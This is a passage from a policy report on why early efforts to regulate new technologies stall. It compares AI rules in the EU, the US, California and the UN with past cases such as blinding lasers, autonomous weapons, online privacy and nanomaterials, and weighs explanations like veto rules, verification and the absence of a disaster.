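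The rules have only just reached stage 4. The AI Office is using its legal powers but has announced no fine or corrective order. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and the Commission has proposed 38 more. Soares reports that President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. In a letter, campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which signed the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Ojanen and colleagues' experts would probably agree, since they thought enforcement would matter more than legal detail.

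### The United States

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order brought the United States to stage 3 before the EU. But it rested on presidential authority rather than a new statute, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The federal government returned to stage 0 on model safety.

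Congress did legislate on one narrow harm, the publication of sexual images without the subject's consent. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made this a crime, including when the images are made with AI, and requires websites to remove them on request. The EU's only new ban in 2026 covers much the same harm. As with children's data in 1998, legislators agreed most easily on an abuse with identifiable victims and hardly any defenders.

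California went further, although Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024. In September 2025 he signed a narrower one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those above the revenue threshold must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, so part of the law applies before release. The law took effect in January 2026 and is at stage 3.

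The same model can be subject to different rules in different places. A model trained with 5×10²⁴ operations is subject to only the basic duties in Europe and none under the Californian law. At 5×10²⁵ operations, it falls under Europe's systemic risk rules but not California's law. Both apply only above 10²⁶ operations. Training computation is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to danger, much as particle size was for nanomaterials.

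The technology industry and the Trump administration have tried to override state laws like California's. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the order's effect depends on court rulings and on how much states fear losing the money. Supporters of a single national standard argue that companies should not have to comply with fifty sets of rules, though this argument would be stronger if a federal standard existed to replace the state laws.

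During the autumn of 2026, Trump moved from dismissing the danger of AI to accepting that somebody should manage it, but he did not accept new legal duties for companies. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI under the national intelligence director (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

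On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that governments outside the EU have been wary of AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. This argument fits the United States better than some of its rivals. China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023, and South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026.

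### The United Nations

The UN has concentrated on advice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks for the Dialogue but does not recommend policies. Both deal only with non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, although it signed the Delhi declaration the same month.

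The first Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke for about forty governments that wanted AI rules based on human rights, and warned about arbitrary surveillance and disinformation.

Neither body can adopt a rule, so this strand is at stage 0. The Dialogue resembles the Internet Governance Forum, which has met for two decades without any power to make decisions. The panel could matter more, because governments that disagree about regulation may still use the same evidence. Chesterman, who worked on the 2024 UN advisory report, recalls that governments lacked both the will and the money for a more ambitious institution that year.

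One international agreement on AI creates legal obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it that September. It binds only those that ratify it and leaves governments wide discretion over how to apply it to private companies.

### Limits proposed by the developers

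In late 2026 the companies building the strongest models proposed their own limits. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it in steps as companies show that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limit.

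A language model predicts the next word in a sentence by giving each candidate a probability. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Models that predict better have lower perplexity. The measure gives every model a single number, but developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without lowering its perplexity on ordinary text.

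Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised this problem four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The two companies seem to agree on the idea of a limit, but not on how to measure one.

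Competitors who jointly agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

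Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may well fail. A signed pact on capability limits would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case. A statute imposing the same limits would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

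The proposals are at stage 0. Companies have published safety frameworks under their Seoul promises, but each company writes its own and can change it. Swire's account of privacy self-regulation suggests that agreed limits would last only while developers expected the government to impose stricter ones.

### Whether momentum has faded

The summits are the main evidence for the view that momentum has faded. Governments spoke of catastrophic harm in 2023 and of spreading AI's benefits in 2026, which *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called a decisive shift. The United States also revoked its only general rules on powerful models, and the EU postponed the part of its law that would affect the most businesses.

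The opposing case is that the work moved from summits into law. The EU agreed on rules for general-purpose models a month after the Bletchley summit and began enforcing them after the Delhi summit. In Seoul, companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, which California law now requires of the largest developers. Europe's code of practice also calls for signatories to have a framework, and the AI Office can check whether they follow it.

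The binding rules make the second case stronger, but "moved" is partly the wrong word, because the EU proposed its Act two and a half years before the first summit and the law and the summits developed side by side. California is a clearer example of a summit promise becoming law, though the state's failed 2024 bill also helped prepare for it. Delhi's weak declaration is little evidence about either law, because neither the EU nor California needed the consent of 86 governments.

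So far, the laws mainly regulate what companies disclose and how they manage risk, and none limits how capable a model may become. Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions usually takes a crisis. The hacking incidents of 2026 were alarming, but they led to information requests and new bills and no new statutes. The Commission's strongest remedy, a recall, is also poorly suited to systems that can still be governed before deployment, because companies have not released them.

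## Explanations for why early talks stall

Governments have concluded fewer multilateral treaties of every kind since the early 2000s, so a debate about a new technology may stall for reasons unrelated to the technology. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) found in *When Structures Become Shackles* that formal international law was stagnating in quantity and quality, and that informal rules were replacing it in fields including finance, health, the environment and the internet. They drew on a two-year project involving more than 40 scholars and 30 case studies.

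Israel (2014) is less worried by the fall in new treaties. He argues in *Treaty Stasis* that it can be a sign of success, because once a field has its main treaties, governments may need only bilateral deals and non-binding arrangements to keep it running. This argument fits new technologies poorly, because most of them have no mature treaty to rely on. Governments also still regularly try to negotiate new treaties, but the great powers now find it much harder to agree on binding rules.

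The slowdown lowers the odds for any new treaty and makes comparisons over time harder. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel mines in 1997, before the slowdown, so timing may partly explain why those weapons were banned and autonomous ones have not been. But the slowdown does not explain why the US Congress failed to pass a general privacy law, which required no foreign government's consent. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations, but the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

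### Veto rules

Suppose each of the CCW's 128 parties independently has the same probability p of objecting to a text. Under the consensus rule, the text passes only if no party objects, which has a probability of (1 − p)^128. If p is 1 per cent, the text has about a 28 per cent chance of passing. If p is 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, even though each party is 98 per cent likely to accept the text. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking the same text would take 43 objections.

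However, governments consult allies and often act in blocs, so their decisions are not independent. If the 128 parties behaved as ten blocs, each with the same small probability of objecting, consensus would be much easier to reach.

| Chance that each objects | Consensus among 128 independent states | Consensus among 10 blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% | 99% |
| 1% | 28% | 90% |
| 2% | 8% | 82% |
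| 5% | 0.1% | 60% |

The simple formula can also overestimate the chance of consensus, because opposition usually comes from a few states. Suppose 127 states never object and one objects nine times out of ten. The average chance of an objection is then 0.7 per cent per state, from which the formula gives a 41 per cent chance of consensus, although the real chance is 10 per cent.

Repeated attempts also help less than the formula implies, because a state that objects one year may object again the next. If each year's chance were independent, a text with an 8 per cent chance a year would have better than even odds of passing within ten years. Russia, however, opposed new legal rules on autonomous weapons in 2018 and still opposed them in 2026. Negotiators can also keep weakening a text until nobody objects, so a consensus rule often produces a weak agreement instead of none.

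A government with a veto can stop the others from binding even themselves in that forum because, as *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* points out, modern treaty procedure can require a conference to adopt a text before any state may consent to it. The others can still move to another forum. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after one failed attempt, whereas those working on autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles spanning ten years. The article attributes part of that delay to the pandemic.

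Veto rules do not settle the outcome. The clearest evidence is the laser ban, which governments agreed on in a forum where they expected that any one of them could block it. Talks can also stall without a veto. The parties to the London Protocol can amend it by a two-thirds vote, but their 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. A veto rule gives a determined opponent an easy way to stop a text, but the opponent must have some reason to use the veto.

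### Military value and technological lead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth surveyed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They argue that governments first weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, whether because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or upsets the political order. If governments want restraint, they write, its success depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can follow it in practice, whether rivals can check each other's compliance and how many states have to take part.

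In one explanation, a weapon's military value matters most. Governments have restricted chemical weapons far more successfully than nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but give their owners a decisive advantage. For the same reason, many successful bans cover weapons that armies did not find very useful. A government that leads in a promising technology has the most to lose from a ban, and it usually has the diplomatic weight to resist one.

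A new technology makes this calculation harder. Armies do not yet depend on it, and no one in the military has built a career around it, so it should be easier to give up. But nobody knows how valuable it will become, and a government may refuse to give up something that could later win a war.

Chemical weapons are also the main counterexample to explanations based on usefulness. Gas is militarily useful even when it kills nobody, because soldiers in masks see less, breathe with difficulty and shoot less accurately. If usefulness alone decided whether a weapon was used, more armies would use gas. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint partly to revulsion and partly to fear of retaliation. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War but never against powers that could reply in kind, and Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who could not retaliate. A useful weapon may therefore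 be controllable if several rivals have it and each fears retaliation from the others.

The survey shares a weakness with other studies of past bans. Scholars judge a weapon's military value with hindsight, and a weapon that armies gave up tends to look less valuable afterwards than it did at the time. The survey also covers only weapons. Companies that lead in a civilian technology can block a rule for commercial reasons, as the American internet companies did, but a regulator can overrule a company in a way that no one can overrule a major military power.

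Opposition can also come from a country that is behind in developing the technology. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

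That episode also shows that an early opportunity to govern a technology may not produce a rule. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when influential people seriously considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. Boudreaux and colleagues write that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what would make competition stable. If they are right, some early talks fail because the leading states are still too unequal, and the same proposal might succeed later.

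### Verification

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments often refuse to let inspectors in because inspectors also see things that would help an enemy. Many people assume that governments avoid arms control because they expect rivals to cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, since inspections could dispel that suspicion.

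Their model has two states. One may secretly arm, and the other may monitor it and offer concessions in return for restraint. The state that could arm will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the deal creates, which a cheat loses if caught. G is what the cheat would gain by becoming newly armed instead of being punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the discount factor, which is below 1. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

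Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If a round of arming has a 10 per cent chance of success, the deal holds as long as the monitor would catch at least 16 per cent of attempts that had not yet succeeded. If the chance is 20 per cent, the monitor has to catch at least 43 per cent. A technology that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman then add an upper limit on inspection. Close inspection may reveal a country's weaknesses, so that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections would catch more than 30 per cent of attempts to cheat. A deal is still possible with the slower technology, using inspections that catch between 16 and 30 per cent. With the faster one, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Without the upper limit, some level of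 inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

They tested the model on three arms competitions, using archives and histories. Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and other naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. These powers did not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Factories could switch from civil aircraft to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard".

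In Iraq after 1991, the office assigned to hide the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest demand would endanger the regime. Iraq had no prohibited weapons left by 2003, but it obstructed the most intrusive visits because the United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him.

The best evidence for the theory comes from the superpowers' negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, in which the inspection plan changed while the weapons and rivals stayed much the same. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, but its own officials eventually decided they could not accept them on American soil. In the second round, from 1985, negotiators limited intrusive access to a single production site and found a sensor that could identify a banned missile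 without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

The three competitions account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures their size, not how much of the spending was caused by the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Coe and Vaynman chose cases in which leaders discussed inspections at length, so the study may overstate how often inspections are the obstacle.

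Several agreements work without inspectors, which counts against the theory that talks stall when compliance can't be inspected. Scharre and Lamberth list the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 ban on gas and the CCW as examples. The ban on biological weapons has no inspection system either, although factories can hide such weapons fairly easily, and some parties have broken it. Governments sometimes accept a rule they cannot enforce, particularly if they do not much want the weapon.

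Negotiators can also narrow a rule to avoid the problem of verification, as they did in 1995 when they left production out of the protocol on blinding lasers. Some governments have asked whether anyone could verify limits on autonomous weapons, but the disputes of 2021 and 2026 were mainly about whether to negotiate at all.

Verification may become a larger obstacle with military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet prove that a model is safe, so a government might have to hand over the model and any secrets it contained. Fujimoto and Benz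 conclude that AI researchers need to develop better tools before limits on military AI are practical.

### Clear lines and campaign messages

A rule works best if everyone can tell when somebody has broken it. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans, such as those on poison gas and blinding lasers, generally lasted longer than rules about when an army may use a weapon. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict which targets submarines and aircraft could attack. Armies and navies held back at first, but they began attacking prohibited targets when the limits proved impractical in combat.

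A precisely worded ban can still fail to prevent the harm it targets. The Hague declarations of 1899 banned projectiles filled with gas, so Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think a ban on a new weapon should refer to its purpose, as the laser ban does, because negotiators are unlikely to foresee the technical details.

Autonomous weapons are hard to define because autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon. A drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one with a remote pilot, so even the description that delegates agreed on in September 2026 does not identify a class of objects that a treaty could abolish.

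The lack of visible victims also makes campaigning harder. Political scientists who compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons in 2020 thought the campaign against autonomous weapons had followed the other two too closely. Landmine campaigners had visible victims, casualty figures from field hospitals, and studies suggesting that mines rarely changed the result of a conflict. Campaigners against lasers could appeal to the common fear of going blind. Autonomous weapons produce no characteristic injury, and the phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the danger sound like science fiction. The argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians could also weaken as the technology improves.

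The same researchers suggested arguing that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and asking governments to require human control rather than ban a type of weapon. They also wanted the CCW to consider majority voting. Their comparison covered two successful campaigns and one unfinished one, so it could not show which parts of a strategy mattered most.

Later events provide a partial test. The September 2026 report came close to the wording they recommended, which helped delegates agree on a text, but the main opponents still did not accept a treaty. The CCW has not tried majority voting. Campaigners are still revising their approach, and *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, offers them strategies on messages, partners and tactics for "challenging times".

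Unclear boundaries do not always prevent rules. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties look simple because their drafters put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. Many treaties between Washington and Moscow were also complicated, but they needed only two parties and mostly limited weapons in peacetime. Legislators can also choose a workable line where no natural one exists, as Britain did with 14 days for embryos and the EU did with training computation for AI models. Opponents can argue over vague boundaries, but governments that want a rule usually find a definition good enough to start with.

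### The missing disaster

Many scholars think lawmakers regulate after something terrible happens. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, calls it a commonplace that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. If so, talks about a technology that has not yet hurt anyone will tend to stall. Kingdon's account of policy windows also suggests this.

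Carpenter and Sin examine the US drug law of 1938. The 1906 law it replaced was widely recognised as obsolete, but the replacement bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the official history of the FDA, the US drug regulator. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the raspberry-flavoured mixture only for taste, appearance and smell.

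Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 patients, many of them children with sore throats, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. They could legally seize the drug only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law.

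Congress passed the new act in June 1938, including a section on new drugs that legislators had added because of the deaths. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments over the bill had ended by 1937 and that the disaster hastened its passage. Because the bill was almost finished when the deaths occurred, they could quickly lead to a law. A disaster in 1930 might have led to little more than hearings.

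The law that follows a disaster may not address its cause. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. The disaster helped supporters of a pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962, get it through Congress. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the main changes concerned whether drugs worked, since the FDA had already been responsible for their safety for more than twenty years.

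The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. Historians who start from a famous law and look backwards will often find a scandal, especially if they count events as different as a book, an explosion and a slow epidemic. They are less likely to study the scandals that changed nothing. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018) documents one such failure. Between 1938 and 1982, American officials repeatedly tried to control popular psychiatric drugs already on the market, and mostly failed. The FDA could more easily regulate a new drug before it had many users than one that doctors and patients had come to rely on.

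The three early debates that ended in rules between 1975 and 1998 are a more serious problem for the theory, because none of them needed a disaster. In the laser case, a Chinese sales leaflet and an American army contract took the place of one. Credible evidence of an approaching danger sometimes leads to rules just as actual harm does, although such evidence is harder to produce when a technology's effects are uncertain.

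Without such evidence, officials may also allow a use despite their doubts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can survive, and that political pressure leads officials to accept the more hopeful estimates. An industry developing a new technology can press regulators in the same way.

Arms control may have the same difficulty. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Cold War negotiators took limits seriously because they had reason to fear a catastrophe. The longer several countries hold nuclear weapons without using them, the harder it is to revive that fear. A period without disaster can weaken support for rules even if the danger has not changed.

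### Soft law as bridge or substitute

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) gives the standard account of why governments choose non-binding rules, or soft law. Soft law is easier to negotiate, lets governments keep more national control and suits subjects that nobody yet understands well. Governments can try it out, learn from it and later make it binding.

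A voluntary code can also become a substitute for binding rules. It gives ministers something to announce, and companies can cite it as a reason to delay legislation, so pressure for a binding rule weakens even if few people follow the code. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by 2019 and found that only about three in ten publicly mentioned any way to enforce or implement them. The count shows how little most programmes committed anyone to do, but not that legislatures would have passed laws without them. In many countries, the realistic alternative in 2019 was probably no rules at all.

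The earlier cases support both views. Voluntary schemes helped lead to Britain's 1990 Act on embryo research and California's law on AI developers, but American privacy codes faded and no general privacy statute followed.

Swire argues that industries regulate themselves mainly to avoid something worse, which may explain the difference. Embryo researchers had reason to fear a ban, while American websites had little to fear after 2001. This explanation rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it on a large sample.

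Scharre and Lamberth found that whether an arms control agreement was legally binding had little or no bearing on its success. Armies broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second. Since 1985, members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, have controlled exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from developing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, although no formal agreement required it.

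That finding applies mainly to rivals that have no court above them and keep their word because they fear retaliation. But governments can fine companies, which is one reason compulsory reporting on nanomaterials drew more responses than the voluntary schemes. So a non-binding text may be enough for governments that can punish one another directly, but it is a poor replacement for a statute when the people at risk cannot retaliate.

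## The cases compared in matched pairs

Most explanations for stalled talks fit several cases, and an advocate could stretch any of them to fit the rest. Comparing closely similar efforts that ended differently is a stricter test.

### Coding rules and table

The table covers twelve efforts as they stood in December 2026, coded by these rules:

- Years run from the first time a government, public agency or intergovernmental meeting took up the technology to the date a binding rule began to apply. A plus sign means that no such rule applies yet.
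- The stage is the highest that a rule has reached in the place, and for the use, that the row names.
- Leading developers are the companies, laboratories or armed forces closest to using the technology. The entry gives their position when governments made the decision, or their latest position if governments have not decided.
- A clear line exists if an inspector or a rival could tell from the text whether somebody had crossed it. "Partly" means that officials have a test but still dispute what it covers.
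- A lever is an existing statute, treaty or funding programme that could carry the rule.
- A focusing event must involve sudden, visible harm. Alarming news about what a technology might do does not count.

| Case | Years | Stage | Decision rule | Leading developers | Clear line | Lever | Focusing event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | 2 (1974–76) | 4 | One agency director | Asked for rules | Yes | Yes, grants | No |
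| Embryo research, Britain | 9 (1982–91) | 4 | Majority in Parliament | Wanted a licensing law | Yes | No | No |
| Blinding lasers | 24 (1974–98) | 3 | Consensus of states | US opposed, then agreed | Yes | Yes, CCW | No |
| Children's online privacy, US | 3 (1997–2000) | 4 | Majorities in Congress | Little opposition | Yes | No | No |
| General online privacy, US | 29+ (from 1997) | 1 | Majorities in Congress | Mostly opposed | Partly | No | No |
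| Nanomaterials in cosmetics, EU | 9 (2004–13) | 4 | Majorities of governments and Parliament | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No |
| Nanoscale forms of existing chemicals, US | 12 (2005–17) | 3 | Agency, after White House review | Opposed | Partly | Yes | No |
| Ocean fertilisation | 19+ (from 2007) | 2 | Two-thirds vote, then ratification | Few and small | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Solar geoengineering | 16+ (from 2010) | 1 | Consensus of states | US opposed | No | No | No |
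| Autonomous weapons | 13+ (from 2013) | 1 | Consensus of states | US and Russia opposed | Partly | Yes, CCW | No |
| General-purpose AI, EU | 5 (2020–25) | 4 | Majorities of governments and Parliament | Divided | Yes | Partly | No |
| General-purpose AI, summits | 3+ (from 2023) | 1 | Each government signs or declines | Divided | No | No | Partly |

Two binding schemes are missing from the matched pairs. European data protection law was first written for computers in general, before the commercial internet existed, and the rules on domain-name disputes came through private contracts.

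National or EU bodies decided seven of the efforts, and six of those now have a binding rule. The other five depended on agreement among states, and only one of them, the laser ban, is in force. None of these seven binding rules followed a focusing event. But the domestic and international efforts differ in many ways besides who decided them, and most of the international ones concern weapons or the climate, so this section compares pairs of cases that are more alike.

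### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Governments discussed both weapons under the CCW, where a single objection can block a text, and the United States at first opposed new law on both. Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers had concluded that existing law allowed soldiers to blind an enemy deliberately. The consensus rule alone therefore cannot explain why one effort succeeded and the other has not.

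The 1995 conference is an even closer comparison. According to SIPRI, its main tasks were to strengthen the protocol on landmines and to consider one on lasers, and it completed only the laser protocol. The same delegates negotiated both in the same weeks, under the same decision rule. Landmines had thousands of victims and far more press coverage, while nobody could point to a soldier injured in battle by a blinding weapon since the talks began. If visible harm were the main requirement, the landmine text should have passed first. The clearest difference is that armies already relied on mines.

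The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* uses the landmine talks to warn that waiting for consensus can mean accepting whatever the most reluctant states will allow. This was also true of the laser talks, but in that case the most reluctant state changed its position.

Lasers also had a clearer boundary than autonomous weapons, which many writers treat as the decisive difference, but that boundary was not clear when the negotiations opened. Doswald-Beck recalls that the United States thought weapons "specifically designed" to blind could include those that also had other functions. France thought the phrase meant designed exclusively to blind, and Britain preferred "primarily". The delegates also disagreed about how poor a victim's sight had to be to count as blind. Austria's proposal used a World Health Organization category that began at 20/200,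 and the American one used 20/400. A leading eye specialist told them that neither figure suited laser injuries, because a laser destroys patches of the retina, while the scale measures blur. The delegates kept a figure anyway, partly to make it possible to establish a violation, and added a description in words.

They settled all this in four half-days because they had already decided to have a rule. The clear line was partly a result of the agreement, so the lack of one is weaker evidence about why the talks on autonomous weapons stalled. The events of November 2026 support this. By then delegates had a working description of the weapons, and Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" (Løvold), neither of which concerned a definition.

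Two differences hold up better. First, armies could give up blinding lasers and still keep the range-finders and target markers they valued, whereas they expect autonomy to become more useful. Second, the opposition in 1995 came from one government, which its legislators could embarrass. In 2026 at least two governments were opposed, and no comparable pressure on Russia was visible.

The timing of a weapon's arrival may matter. In a blog post on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2019) published the argument that the best chance of control comes when a battle-ready version is imminent, because the danger is then no longer abstract. Lasers fit this argument well. Armed drones that can strike independently have now appeared, but the conference still did not agree to negotiate. Either imminence is not enough, or the brief opportunity described in the post had already passed.

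### Children's and general online privacy

Congress and the FTC dealt with both children's online privacy and general online privacy, using the same survey. Congress passed the children's law about seven months after FTC staff began examining websites. The FTC asked for a general law in May 2000, and more than 26 years later Congress has not passed one.

The two cases differed in the sympathy that child victims attract, the simple age limit, the cost to industry and the political moment. By the time the FTC wanted a general law, a presidential election was approaching. The pacing problem cannot explain the different outcomes, because children's websites were changing as fast as other websites. Soft law does not explain them either, because the White House had encouraged voluntary codes for both.

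The temporary ban on internet access taxes helps separate these factors. It passed in the same 1998 spending act as the Child Online Protection Act and involved no victims, but it saved companies and their customers money. An internet bill therefore did not need child victims to get through Congress. Child victims were also not enough to produce a working rule, since the courts blocked the Child Online Protection Act.

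Later attempts to strengthen children's privacy are a more informative comparison. Children are as sympathetic now as they were in 1998, but the disputes that had blocked general privacy law were still holding up the newer bills in early 2026. Raising the age limit would also affect many more of the users companies earn money from. Both comparisons suggest that the cost to established interests matters more than who the victims are, though Congress has also changed since 1998.

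### Nanomaterials in the EU and the United States

The EU acted faster than the United States on cosmetics, as the usual contrast between them suggests, but more slowly on industrial chemicals. The American reporting rule took effect in August 2017, while the EU's amended chemicals law did not require firms to describe their nanoscale forms until January 2020. The EU took about sixteen years, counting from 2004, and the United States took about twelve, counting from 2005.

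The larger difference is in what the rules require. An EU firm has to show that its nanoscale forms are safe, while an American firm has to report only what it knows or can reasonably find out. American industry groups did not prevent a rule, but the version that came out of White House review no longer required firms to notify EPA of new uses. Counting stages misses this kind of defeat, because a rule can reach stage 3 after opponents have greatly weakened it.

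Neither the EU nor the United States had a disaster, and both struggled to define a nanomaterial, so neither factor explains the difference in the strength of their rules. Voluntary schemes do not explain it well either, because Britain tried one and was still subject to the EU rules as a member at the time. Both sides also had an existing law to build on. The EU could amend its laws as they came up for revision, but EPA's rules for existing nanomaterials needed approval from an office that could in practice hold them indefinitely.

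### Annex and article amendments to the London Protocol

This pair is the closest match of the five. The 2006 annex change on storing carbon dioxide and the 2009 article change on exporting it removed obstacles for the same industry. Largely the same states adopted both, but only the 2006 change is in force.

The main difference is the amendment procedure, under which a government that does not respond counts as accepting a change to an annex but not a change to an article. The faster route for annexes could still involve parliaments. Australia's Department of the Environment and Heritage noted that future amendments would still go before the parliament's treaties committee.

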